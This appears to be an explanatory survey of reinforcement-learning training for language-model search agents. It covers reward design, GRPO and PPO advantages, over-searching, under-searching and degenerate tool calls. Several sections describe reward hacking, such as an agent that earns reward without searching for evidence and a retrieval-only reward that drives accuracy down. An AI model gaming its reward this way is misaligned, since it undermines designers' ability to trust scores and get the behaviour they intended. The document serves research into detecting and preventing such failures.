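# Reward hacking and degenerate tool use in language models trained by reinforcement learning to search

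## How a search agent is trained with a rule-based reward

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine while it works on a question, read the results, and then search again or answer. Earlier systems that combined language models with retrieval mostly followed a fixed routine of one search and then one answer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe the search agent as a break with that routine, because the model's output determines when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

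Developers first got this behaviour by writing elaborate prompts or by training models to imitate recorded examples of good searching. Fixed prompts adapt badly to new kinds of question, and good recordings are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning needs neither, because the model learns from its own attempts. It attempts a question, usually several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In most of this work, the program just compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores the earlier steps. This is called a rule-based reward because no learned model judges the answer, and an outcome reward because only the result counts. *KnowGPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, calls outcome-based reinforcement learning the dominant approach and notes that most systems still rely on one right-or-wrong score at the end.

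Models trained this way often answer much better than before, but some also pick up unwanted habits, such as repeating near-identical queries, sending empty queries, or no longer searching or answering at all. Understanding these habits requires some knowledge of how the training works. The *policy* is the language model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next token (a word or piece of a word). A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, queries, returned passages and answer.

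### Two recipes and seven question sets

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method that much later work copies or modifies. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method with a different reward. Both methods train models from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The following pages explain some of the terms used in the table.

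| | Search-R1 | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | 3, 7, 14 | 7, 32 |
| Training questions | NQ and HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Reward | exact match | token F1, or 0.1 for a well-formed answer with an F1 of zero |
| Algorithm | PPO by default, GRPO as the alternative | GRPO |
| Passages per search | 3 | 5 |
| Rollouts per question under GRPO | 5 | 5 |
| Clip range, KL coefficient | 0.2, 0.001 | 0.2, 0.001 |

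The standard tests are seven public question sets. NQ (Natural Questions), TriviaQA and PopQA contain general questions, most of which depend on a single fact. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so each question is worth 0.8 points and small differences in score mean little.

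The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, trained from a base model with PPO, scored 0.431 on average over the seven sets, against 0.304 for a single fixed retrieval step and 0.276 for the same kind of training without a search engine. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average, 0.403, from its own run of the recipe. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) still used the recipe to train agents in November 2026, adding a small bonus for correct format.

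### One rollout

The Search-R1 prompt tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags each time it receives new information, put any query inside search tags, and put the final answer inside answer tags. It also tells the model that it can search "as many times as you want", but the software enforces a limit.

In one example from Jin and colleagues, the question is in what city and state the singer who released the women's fragrance Curious was born. The reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". The policy first wrote a line of reasoning about what it had to find out, then the query "Curious fragrance information". At the closing search tag, the software halted generation, passed the query to the retriever, and inserted the results into the rollout between information tags. The results identified the singer as Britney Spears. Generation resumed with the passages in the context, and the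 policy searched for Spears's birthplace, which the retrieved passage gave as McComb, Mississippi. The policy then ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving the correct answer. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, a sign that the agent had learned to check its conclusion. But the second search had already returned both the city and the state, so the third also fits the definition of over-search (searching when the answer is already known or already retrieved), and the score is 1 under either interpretation.

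A rollout is limited to four actions, 500 tokens per turn of model-written text, and 4,096 tokens for the whole sequence. Retrieved text has a separate limit of 500 tokens. In Jin and colleagues' published algorithm, the answer counts as an action, so the Curious rollout used all four actions, and a fourth search would have ended it without an answer. Chandradevan and colleagues allow four search turns followed by a separate turn for the answer. A turn that contains neither a complete query nor a complete answer still uses up an action. After such a turn, the Search-R1 software appends the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and generation continues.

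### Why the retrieved text stays out of the loss

The policy writes the reasoning, queries and answer in a rollout, and the retriever supplies passages from Wikipedia. Training uses a quantity called the loss to raise or lower the probability of the tokens in the rollout. This makes no sense for the retrieved tokens, because the policy did not choose them. If a rollout earned a high reward, raising their probability would train the policy to recite encyclopedia entries.

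Both recipes therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of the loss calculation. The passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the policy writes next. *SearchMaster* (2026), a later method in which one model both writes the training questions and answers them, also masks tool results. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343, and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.303 to 0.262. Training was also less stable.

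### Scoring the answer

Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. The text is normalised before the comparison. A widely copied script, included in the retrieval toolkit PyTerrier, lowercases the text and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. If a question has several acceptable references, the usual code, such as a scoring script on Hugging Face, takes the best score among them.

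Token F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the policy had answered the fragrance question with only "McComb", EM would be 0 because the state is missing. Precision would be 1 (the only word is right), recall would be 1/2 (one of two reference words), and F1 would be 0.67. The fuller answer "McComb, Mississippi, United States" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it also gets 0 under EM and 0.67 under F1. "Houston" gets 0 under both. F1 therefore gives partial credit to inexact answers that contain correct words, which leaves some room for padding. In the runs of Xu and colleagues, the F1 reward produced slightly longer answers, with a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42 under EM over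 the first 250 training steps.

Under the plain EM reward of Search-R1, a rollout with no answer scores 0 because the program has nothing to compare, and a wrong answer also scores 0. A confident but wrong "Houston" therefore gets the same reward as a rollout that ran out of actions or stopped in the middle of a sentence. Some recipes also reward correct formatting. ReSearch gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for a malformed one, and Chandradevan and colleagues add 0.2 to EM for a well-formed rollout. Even small rules like these can produce odd results. In ReSearch, a rambling answer with an F1 of 0.05 scores 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a well-formed answer with no correct word in it.

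### From five scores to an update

A score of 1 is more unusual on a hard question than on an easy one, so training algorithms compare each score with a baseline. The difference, often rescaled, is called the *advantage*. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same question. Let the policy produce five rollouts, of which two are correct, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36 (twice) and 0.16 (three times), their average is 0.24, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.49. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

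$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.4}{0.49}=+1.22,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.4}{0.49}=-0.82.$$

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimisation losses, points out that the exact values of group advantages depend on a convention. In this example, some code would divide the sum of the squared distances by four instead of five, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55 and advantages of about +1.10 and −0.73.

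If only one of the five rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2 and each of the others gets −0.5, so a rare success is weighted heavily. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal about the question.

The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

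Here $G$ is the number of rollouts per question, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens the policy wrote in rollout $i$. The mask restricts the inner sum to those tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes as training proceeds.

The clip keeps single updates small. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout stops improving the objective once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and lowering the probability of a token in a wrong rollout stops improving it at 0.8 times. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clip because the unclipped version led to excessively large updates. The last term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have drifted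 from those of a reference model, normally the model before training, and is weighted by $\beta$. GRPO puts this penalty directly in the loss rather than in the reward, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Both recipes use a low weight of 0.001, and a later section discusses how much the penalty can restrain the policy.

The two other common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the rollout's final reward from the text so far. With Jin and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is essentially the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, so the advantage can vary within a rollout.

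Plain REINFORCE, the oldest of the three, has no baseline, and Xu and colleagues describe the version they tested the same way. The reward scales the update, so with rewards of 1 and 0, a correct rollout becomes more likely and a failed one has no direct effect.

Under GRPO with an outcome reward, every token that the policy wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the Curious rollout was one of the two correct ones in the group above, the search that found McComb and the redundant search after it both get +1.22. In a wrong rollout, an excellent query gets −0.82, the same as the careless last step that made the answer wrong. Over many thousands of rollouts, some of this misassigned credit averages out, because useful searches appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. But harmless redundant searches also appear in correct rollouts, and the score doesn't penalize them.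 *KnowGPO* makes the general point that a single score at the end doesn't show how much each search decision contributed.

Tokens in rollouts with equal advantages can still have different weights, because the objective divides by $n_i$. Each token in a failed rollout of 1,000 tokens is penalized half as much as each token in a failed rollout of 500. *OR Else* mentions earlier work that found this kind of bias towards longer responses and proposed a corrected objective.

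### Reward hacking, training collapse and useful extra searching

An increase in searches during training may be a good sign. Jin and colleagues saw valid searches per rollout rise together with the reward, and Chen and colleagues saw the same on multi-hop questions, where one search is rarely enough. The training is meant to produce this kind of useful extra searching, where accuracy rises with the number of searches.

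Accuracy and the number of searches rise together, but this does not prove that the searches caused the gain. Chandradevan and colleagues had a trained agent and its untrained starting point share the work of writing each rollout, for example with one writing the queries and the other doing the reasoning, and measured accuracy for all sixteen ways of dividing the work. Better query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the improvement. For two of the models, giving the untrained version the passages that the trained version had retrieved added at most 3 points of EM, whereas letting the trained version do the reasoning added 11 to 22. One 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.9 to 1.6 searches per question on HotpotQA while its EM rose from 9.2% to 38.9%. Over the same training, the share of its rollouts with a well-formed answer rose from 51% to 97%, which probably explains much of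 the gain.

Extra searches can also fail to improve a model's score. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different algorithms under an exact-match (EM) reward. The PPO version averaged 1.97 searches and scored 0.422, while the REINFORCE version averaged 1.35 and scored 0.437. On the three general question sets, both scored 0.520, although the PPO version made nearly twice as many calls. The extra calls were wasteful, but they were not reward hacking because they earned no additional reward.

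*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the designer's goal. It can happen only when what the program scores differs from what the designer wants. Under plain EM that difference is fairly small. On NQ, Chandradevan and colleagues traced 38% of one model's EM gain to the way it wrote its final answers. Under more lenient scoring that share dropped to −5%, so this part of the gain came from learning the expected form of an answer rather than more facts. Few people would object to that. Bonuses create larger differences, because a rule that rewards every search call also rewards empty ones unless the designer excludes them.

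Whether a run counts as reward hacking can depend on what the designer wanted. In the same set of experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model made 1.4 searches per question on NQ before training and none afterwards, while its EM rose from 29.0% to 32.2%. This is a small success if the designer only wants correct answers, but it is reward hacking if the designer wants answers backed by evidence, because the agent earns reward without searching for any.

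*Training collapse* is easier to recognise because the reward also falls and stays down. Jin and colleagues saw it under GRPO after many training steps, while PPO remained stable in their runs. Xu and colleagues saw it under PPO too, when the prompt required explicit reasoning before each action. They print rollouts from three stages of training. An early rollout is normal, and one from the middle still ends in a correct answer, but only after a string of empty or repeated reasoning tags. In a late one, the model makes no valid search or declines to answer.

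The middle stage shows how a run can pass from one condition to the other. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of reasoning tags had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward, compared with roughly zero in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that the policy had started adding more tags because tags had become associated with reward. A moderate correlation over ten steps is thin evidence, but if they are right, the collapse began with training reinforcing this habit while the reward curve still looked normal.

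## The degenerate patterns and how they are measured

In Xu and colleagues' runs, the reward curve looked normal while a degenerate pattern was spreading. Researchers therefore also read the rollouts and count the behaviors in them.

### Six patterns

The table gives an invented rollout for each of the six patterns. All six answer the same question, "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" The correct answer is Denmark, because the architect, Jørn Utzon, was born in Copenhagen.

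| Pattern | Invented rollout | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate queries | Searches "Sydney Opera House architect" and finds Utzon's name and birthplace. Searches "architect of Sydney Opera House", then "who designed the Sydney Opera House", and gets the same passages. Answers "Denmark". | 1 |
| Search for a known fact | Writes that Utzon came from Copenhagen, the capital of Denmark. Searches "which country is Copenhagen in". Answers "Denmark". | 1 |
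| Empty or malformed calls | Sends a query that consists of one space, then a query with a broken closing tag. Answers "Denmark" from memory. | 1 |
| Ritual search | Searches "architecture", gets a passage about Gothic churches and never refers to it. Answers "Denmark" from memory. | 1 |
| No search | Reasons that a building in Sydney must have an Australian architect. Answers "Australia". | 0 |
| No answer | Finds Utzon and his birthplace, then searches for his family and his other buildings until the rollout reaches its limit. | 0 |

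Four of the six rollouts earn the full reward under exact match, so the score alone doesn't show what is wrong with them. Answering without a search is a fault only if the agent needed to search. Answering "Denmark" from memory, for example, would have been quick and correct.

All of these patterns have counterparts in real systems. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between rewriting a query heavily and resubmitting an earlier one. They repeated queries less on familiar kinds of question, which suggests that repetition is a last resort. Needless tool calls are also common outside search. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) counted an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although the models could easily have answered them without tools. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers called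 tools about 65% more often than other open models, but this comparison was between different models, not the same model before and after training.

Call counts can also miss failed calls, so a model that fails to call a tool may appear to be choosing not to. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a prompt to reason before acting led Llama-3.3-70B to describe the calls it was about to make without ever producing a valid one. Its call count dropped almost to zero, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

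Ignored results are harder to spot, because a correct answer could have come from memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) therefore uses tools that return values no model would guess, so a model can be right only if it used the result. The best of 19 models used its tools cleanly in 86% of cases. On control tasks that need no tool, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 points because the Llama model called a tool almost regardless of the task. Rewards for individual searches can also teach an agent to make calls only to earn the reward, which a later section covers.

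Search agents often fail to answer because they run out of context. In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as ordinary search agents with a 64,000-token context limit. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that demands long web searches, between 59% and 65% of the rollouts reached that limit before producing an answer. A simple count of missing answers would not distinguish these rollouts from learned answer avoidance, which the next section explains.

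### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | Average number of tool calls in a rollout | Whether the calls contributed anything |
| Duplicate share | Queries that repeat an earlier one | Reworded queries that return the same passages |
| Valid-call ratio | Calls that the software can execute | Well-formed but pointless queries |
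| Turn-limit share | Rollouts cut off by the limit on turns | Rollouts that end without an answer for other reasons |
| Answer rate | Rollouts that end with an answer | Whether the answer is a guess |
| Over-search rate | Searches that the agent could have skipped | Searches that replaced a correct belief with a wrong one |
| Under-search rate | Wrong results in steps without a search | Whether a search would have helped |
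| Correct answers per call | Correct answers divided by tool calls | Agents that never search, for which it has no value |

The measured gap between two agents can depend heavily on whether one counts queries or turns, because some agents send several queries in one turn. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight agents that used the same tools and retriever. In that comparison, gpt-oss-120b made 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many turns.

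The number of duplicate searches also depends on how a duplicate is defined. Comparing query text finds only exact duplicates. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule that counts two searches as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their queries (a score of closeness in meaning, with a maximum of 1) exceeds 0.9 and at least three of their five results are the same. They count every such pair in a rollout, so five identical searches produce ten duplicates.

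Even this rule probably misses many redundant searches. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 rollouts of one agent and found an average similarity of only 0.66 between consecutive queries, well under Yin and colleagues' threshold, although the two papers may not measure similarity in the same way. The results still overlapped. On average, 7.6 of the ten documents returned by the second search were new, compared with 3.9 from the eighth search onward. Counting new documents is therefore a useful check on any duplicate share, though a search that returns mostly old documents may still find the one the agent needs.

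The share of rollouts that reach the turn limit can also differ from the share of questions left unanswered. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer 38% of the questions, overwhelmingly because its context was full. A count of rollouts that reached the turn limit would have missed most of these failures.

Correct answers per call combines accuracy and effort in one number. GLM 5.1 gave about 3.7 correct answers per hundred searches and gpt-oss-120b about 1.2, calculated from the averages Liu and colleagues report. But the measure favours agents that hardly search. The small Llama model in the previous section, which stopped searching on NQ altogether, would get an infinite score even though it answered two thirds of the questions wrongly.

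### Removing a search to see whether it mattered

The most direct test for over-search is to remove the search and check whether the answer stays the same. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning to search. Both agents used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the questions came from the four multi-hop sets.

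A separate language model, QwQ-32B, first divides each rollout into steps. For a step with a search, the researchers keep everything before the query and append a sentence that commits the agent to answering from its own knowledge. The agent then continues without searching. If QwQ-32B judges the new answer equivalent to the one reached with the search, the step counts as over-search. In the invented Copenhagen rollout, the agent would answer "Denmark" either way, so the search would count. Because the earlier passages remain in the text, the test also detects searches for facts the agent has already retrieved.

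To measure under-search, the researchers take the steps where the agent did not search, ask ChatGPT-4o the same sub-questions, and count how often the agent's answers differ from ChatGPT-4o's. They also compare the number of searches with the number of hops (facts to be chained) that MuSiQue and Bamboogle list for each question.

| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps that count as over-search | 20.2% | 27.7% |
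| Steps without a search that gave a wrong answer | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| MuSiQue questions with more searches than hops | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| MuSiQue questions with fewer searches than hops | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| Bamboogle questions with more searches than hops | 6.4% | 40.8% |

R1-Searcher under-searches more often than Search-R1, which over-searches more often. Their over-search rates differ by less than eight points, but comparing the number of searches with the number of hops suggests a wide gap. The hop-based measure treats extra searches as waste, though some may be second attempts after a poor result. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 was right 17% of the time when it used more searches than the question had hops, and 31% of the time when the numbers matched. Hard questions probably cause both the extra searches and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the extra searches did harm.

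Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe over-search steps as those the agent could have answered correctly without searching, but their procedure only checks whether the agent gives the same answer with and without a search. If an agent wrongly answers "Finland" both times, the step counts as over-search even though the agent needed a better search. A lucky guess also counts, although checking a guess is often sensible. The under-search rate includes every error in a step without a search, so some of R1-Searcher's 63% must be reasoning mistakes or misread passages that no further search would have fixed.

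*SAAS* (2026) reports over-search at two levels: the share of search steps that are redundant, and the share of questions where the agent searched despite already knowing enough to answer. The second figure is useful for agents that search exactly once per question, because they have low call counts and few repeats but may not need most of their searches.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, β-GRPO. They noticed that rollouts with confidently written queries were more often correct, so their reward gives 1 only if the answer is correct and every token of every search query had a probability above a threshold β of 0.4. They applied it to a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and compared it with the same amount of further training under the ordinary reward. The average EM over the seven question sets was 0.344 with β-GRPO and 0.309 without it. The under-search rate was 34.7% with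 β-GRPO and 42.0% without it, while the over-search rate differed less, at 19.9% and 21.1%, so most of the benefit came from searching when it was necessary.

A model without previous search training did not learn to search effectively under this reward. One likely reason is that a correct rollout loses its reward if it contains a hesitant query but always keeps it if it contains no search, and such a model's early queries are mostly hesitant.

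### Visible defects under a correctness-only reward

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked for defects that a program can detect without rerunning anything. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and an exact-match reward, then classified the rollouts on all seven question sets. They counted a rollout as deficient if it contained no search, repeated a query exactly, or included an invalid search, meaning broken tags or a query containing only spaces or punctuation. Some rollouts had several of these defects.

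For the smaller model, 23.4% of the rollouts were deficient. The retrieved passages contained the reference answer in 43.2% of the deficient rollouts and 64.5% of the others. The gap was wider for the larger model, at 37.4% and 67.9%. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because rollouts without a search count as deficient and retrieve nothing. The paper also reports an EM of 19.8% for the smaller model's deficient rollouts and 52.0% for the others, but these would imply an overall EM of 44.5%, and the paper gives 36.0%. The retrieval figures are safer to rely on because they are consistent with each other.

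Most failed retrieval had no visible defect. Of the rollouts that never found the answer, 33.3% were deficient for the smaller model and 19.6% for the larger one. The rest contained properly formed, non-identical queries that didn't find the right passage, so a system could eliminate every blank query and exact repeat and still search badly.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, trains searching and answering in separate stages. In the first stage, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains a reference answer, regardless of the agent's final answer. The second stage uses the usual exact-match reward. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were as follows.

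| | Exact match only | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient rollouts | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved passages contain the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

Average exact match (EM), with each question set weighted equally, rose from 0.336 to 0.363 for the smaller model and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the larger one. Training in separate stages seems to matter, since a single stage that rewarded retrieval and correct answers equally reached only 0.350 with the smaller model.

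After about 50 training steps in the first stage, EM fell abruptly while the retrieval score kept rising. This is reward hacking in the sense used here, because the policy was earning its reward at the expense of correct answers. Wang and colleagues deal with this by switching to the second stage just before EM falls. When they switched later, the model needed much more training to recover.

They also tried subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward of every deficient rollout. After that stage, 5.1% of rollouts were deficient, compared with 14.6% without the penalty, but the final average EM was lower, at 0.347 instead of 0.363. Retrieval during training also fell behind that of the run without the penalty after about 40 steps.

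### Over-searching in newer models

Larger and more recent models over-search too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi K2, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay, had no proper answer, and the correct response was to decline. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which the models correctly declined the others from 54.7% to 47.7%.

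The study measures cost with Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

$$\mathrm{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q \left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A rollout with 300 written tokens, 2,000 read tokens and two searches costs 1,800. An additional search that is useless and returns 600 tokens raises the cost to 2,450 without changing the number of correct answers. Unlike correct answers per call, TPC is defined for an agent that never searches, as long as it answers at least one question correctly.

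When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more, up to 19 turns, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches while TPC kept rising. Higher reasoning effort also raised TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%. That result is weaker evidence of over-search, because TPC also counts reasoning tokens and the increase may come mostly from longer reasoning. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy web collection made TPC 3.6 times as high on average, so a high search count may come from the search engine rather than the policy.

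Prompts help only partly. Three kinds of prompting raised the rate of correct refusals by about 10 to 13 points in a subset of six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discouraged tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them.

The six agents that Liu and colleagues compared show the same weak link between effort and accuracy on much longer searches. The agents answered 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed document collection and human labels for the relevant documents. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1% with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate, at 38.0% with a median of 33. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents that the agents found, although a correlation across six agents is only a rough description.

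In successful rollouts, the agent usually found its evidence early and stopped soon afterwards, while in unsuccessful ones it kept searching but found little. Liu and colleagues estimate that stopping after 20 searches would preserve at most 86% to 92% of correct answers, depending on the agent, so some correct answers do depend on the later searches. But more searching was not what many of the failed rollouts needed. In five of the agents, between 36% and 48% of failures occurred after the agent had already retrieved a document sufficient for the answer, and for Kimi K2.6 the figure was 52%.

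### When more searching is useful

In IterSynth, the number of searches and accuracy both rose over a training run, though mostly not at the same time. The agent is one 8-billion-parameter model that alternates between two roles: a planner, which either sends queries or answers the question, and a synthesizer, which condenses the results into a running summary. Its reward combines the correctness of the final answer with scores from a language-model judge for each turn.

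During the first 45 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of rounds per question rose from about 4 to 12, then fell and settled at 7 to 8. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 0.33 to 0.44 over the whole run, but most of the gain, from 0.34 to 0.42, came between steps 40 and 70, largely while the number of rounds was falling. Someone who stopped the run at step 40 would have seen far more searching with almost no gain in accuracy, and might reasonably have diagnosed search spamming. We can't tell from the curves whether the extra rounds at the peak were wasteful or were exploration from which the policy learned which searches to keep.

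In ModalSearcher, repetition fell during training without any penalty for it. The agent searches for text and images, and its reward gives a weight of 0.9 to a correct answer and 0.1 to valid formatting. Before reinforcement learning, it often repeated the same query when it could not find a clue. Early in training, nearly 20% of rollouts hit the turn limit. Over 110 steps, this share and the number of repeated searches per rollout both declined overall, while accuracy on the training questions rose. Shorter rollouts tend to contain fewer repeated searches anyway, so part of the decline in repetition may just reflect earlier stopping.

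Yin and colleagues also compared the finished agent with the original model, before any training on recorded examples or by reinforcement learning. On 200 questions that required finding new images, the share of image searches that repeated the intention of an earlier search fell from 70.8% to 51.6%. The agent also searched for images on 93.4% of the questions, up from 37.9%, and its searches targeted 73.6% of the images in the reference solutions, up from 19.1%. Across four benchmarks, its accuracy improved on all four, while its total number of searches rose on two and fell on two.

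## How a correctness-only reward leads to too many searches, too few, or no answer

ModalSearcher improved under a simple reward, but some other agents learn to search twice when one search is enough, stop searching, or stop answering. These failures can occur without a bonus for tool use. A correctness-only reward doesn't penalize searches, and it gives a missing answer the same score as a wrong one. It also can't distinguish a good search from a bad one in the same rollout.

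### Searches that cost nothing

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* expresses the lack of a charge as a formula. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a correct answer from memory and $p_1$ the chance after a tool call. If a correct answer is worth $R$ and a call costs $C$, weighted by $\lambda$, then calling the tool has the higher expected reward when

$$p_1-p_0>\frac{\lambda C}{R}.$$

An exact-match reward has no search penalty ($\lambda = 0$), so searching raises the expected reward whenever $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time from memory and 95.5% of the time after a search. Few people would consider that search worthwhile, but it raises the expected reward by 0.005. If each search carried a penalty of 0.05, it would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points to increase the expected reward.

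The paper tested this on competition maths problems, with a Python interpreter as the tool and a limit of 16 tool-call turns. Under a correctness-only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 tool-call turns per problem. The researchers set a generous upper limit on useful calls by taking the largest number the model had needed for a correct answer to each problem in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, then averaging over the problems. The trained models exceeded this limit. When training continued with 0.05 deducted from the reward for a correct answer for each call, the count fell from 6.83 to 2.77, which is good evidence that the correctness-only reward caused the excess, at least in maths.

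The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may not find it. Distinguishing a gain of half a point from chance would take many thousands of rollouts, and GRPO typically compares five at a time. Gains that small can give the policy only a very weak push towards searching. The model probably learns more of its extra searching on questions where a search helps a lot, and then does the same on questions where it doesn't.

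A search can also prevent the model from answering, because a rollout has a limited number of turns and the search may use up the last one. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied this limit while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the Search-R1 reward. The agent averaged 1.72 searches with a limit of 4 search turns and about 8 with a limit of 32. Accuracy was about 5% higher with the shorter limit. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable training on long rollouts, so the additional searches may not have lowered accuracy themselves, but they didn't improve it either, on questions that almost never need more than eight searches.

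### Useless searches share the credit

In the first section's group of five rollouts, every search in the two correct rollouts received +1.22, including the redundant one about McComb, and every search in the three wrong rollouts received −0.82. Whether redundant searching becomes more common depends on how often it occurs in the wrong rollouts. If one wrong rollout also contains a redundant search, the total is 1.22 − 0.82 = +0.40, and redundant searching becomes slightly more common. If two wrong rollouts each contain one, the total is −0.41, and it becomes less common.

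If redundant searches are equally common in correct and wrong rollouts, their contributions to the policy update cancel on average. A habit unrelated to correctness therefore only drifts at random. A habit grows steadily only if it is more common in correct rollouts, for whatever reason.

Training on multi-hop questions can lead a model to search too much on simple ones. Multi-hop questions often require a second search, so rollouts that search again are more often correct, and training strengthens the tendency to search again. The same network also handles simple questions, where little counteracts that tendency. If all five rollouts for a simple question are correct, every advantage is zero, and redundant searches are not penalized. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it follows from the way GRPO computes advantages.

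The algorithm also makes a difference, as the full search counts from Xu and colleagues' comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model show.

| Algorithm | Searches, general questions | EM, general questions | Searches, multi-hop questions | EM, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.96 | 0.520 | 1.98 | 0.348 |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 0.512 | 1.84 | 0.355 |
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 0.520 | 1.68 | 0.354 |

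The PPO version made about two searches whatever the question. It averaged 1.95 on NQ, where one fact is usually enough, and 1.90 on MuSiQue, where questions always need more than one. The REINFORCE version averaged 1.01 on NQ and 2.00 on MuSiQue.

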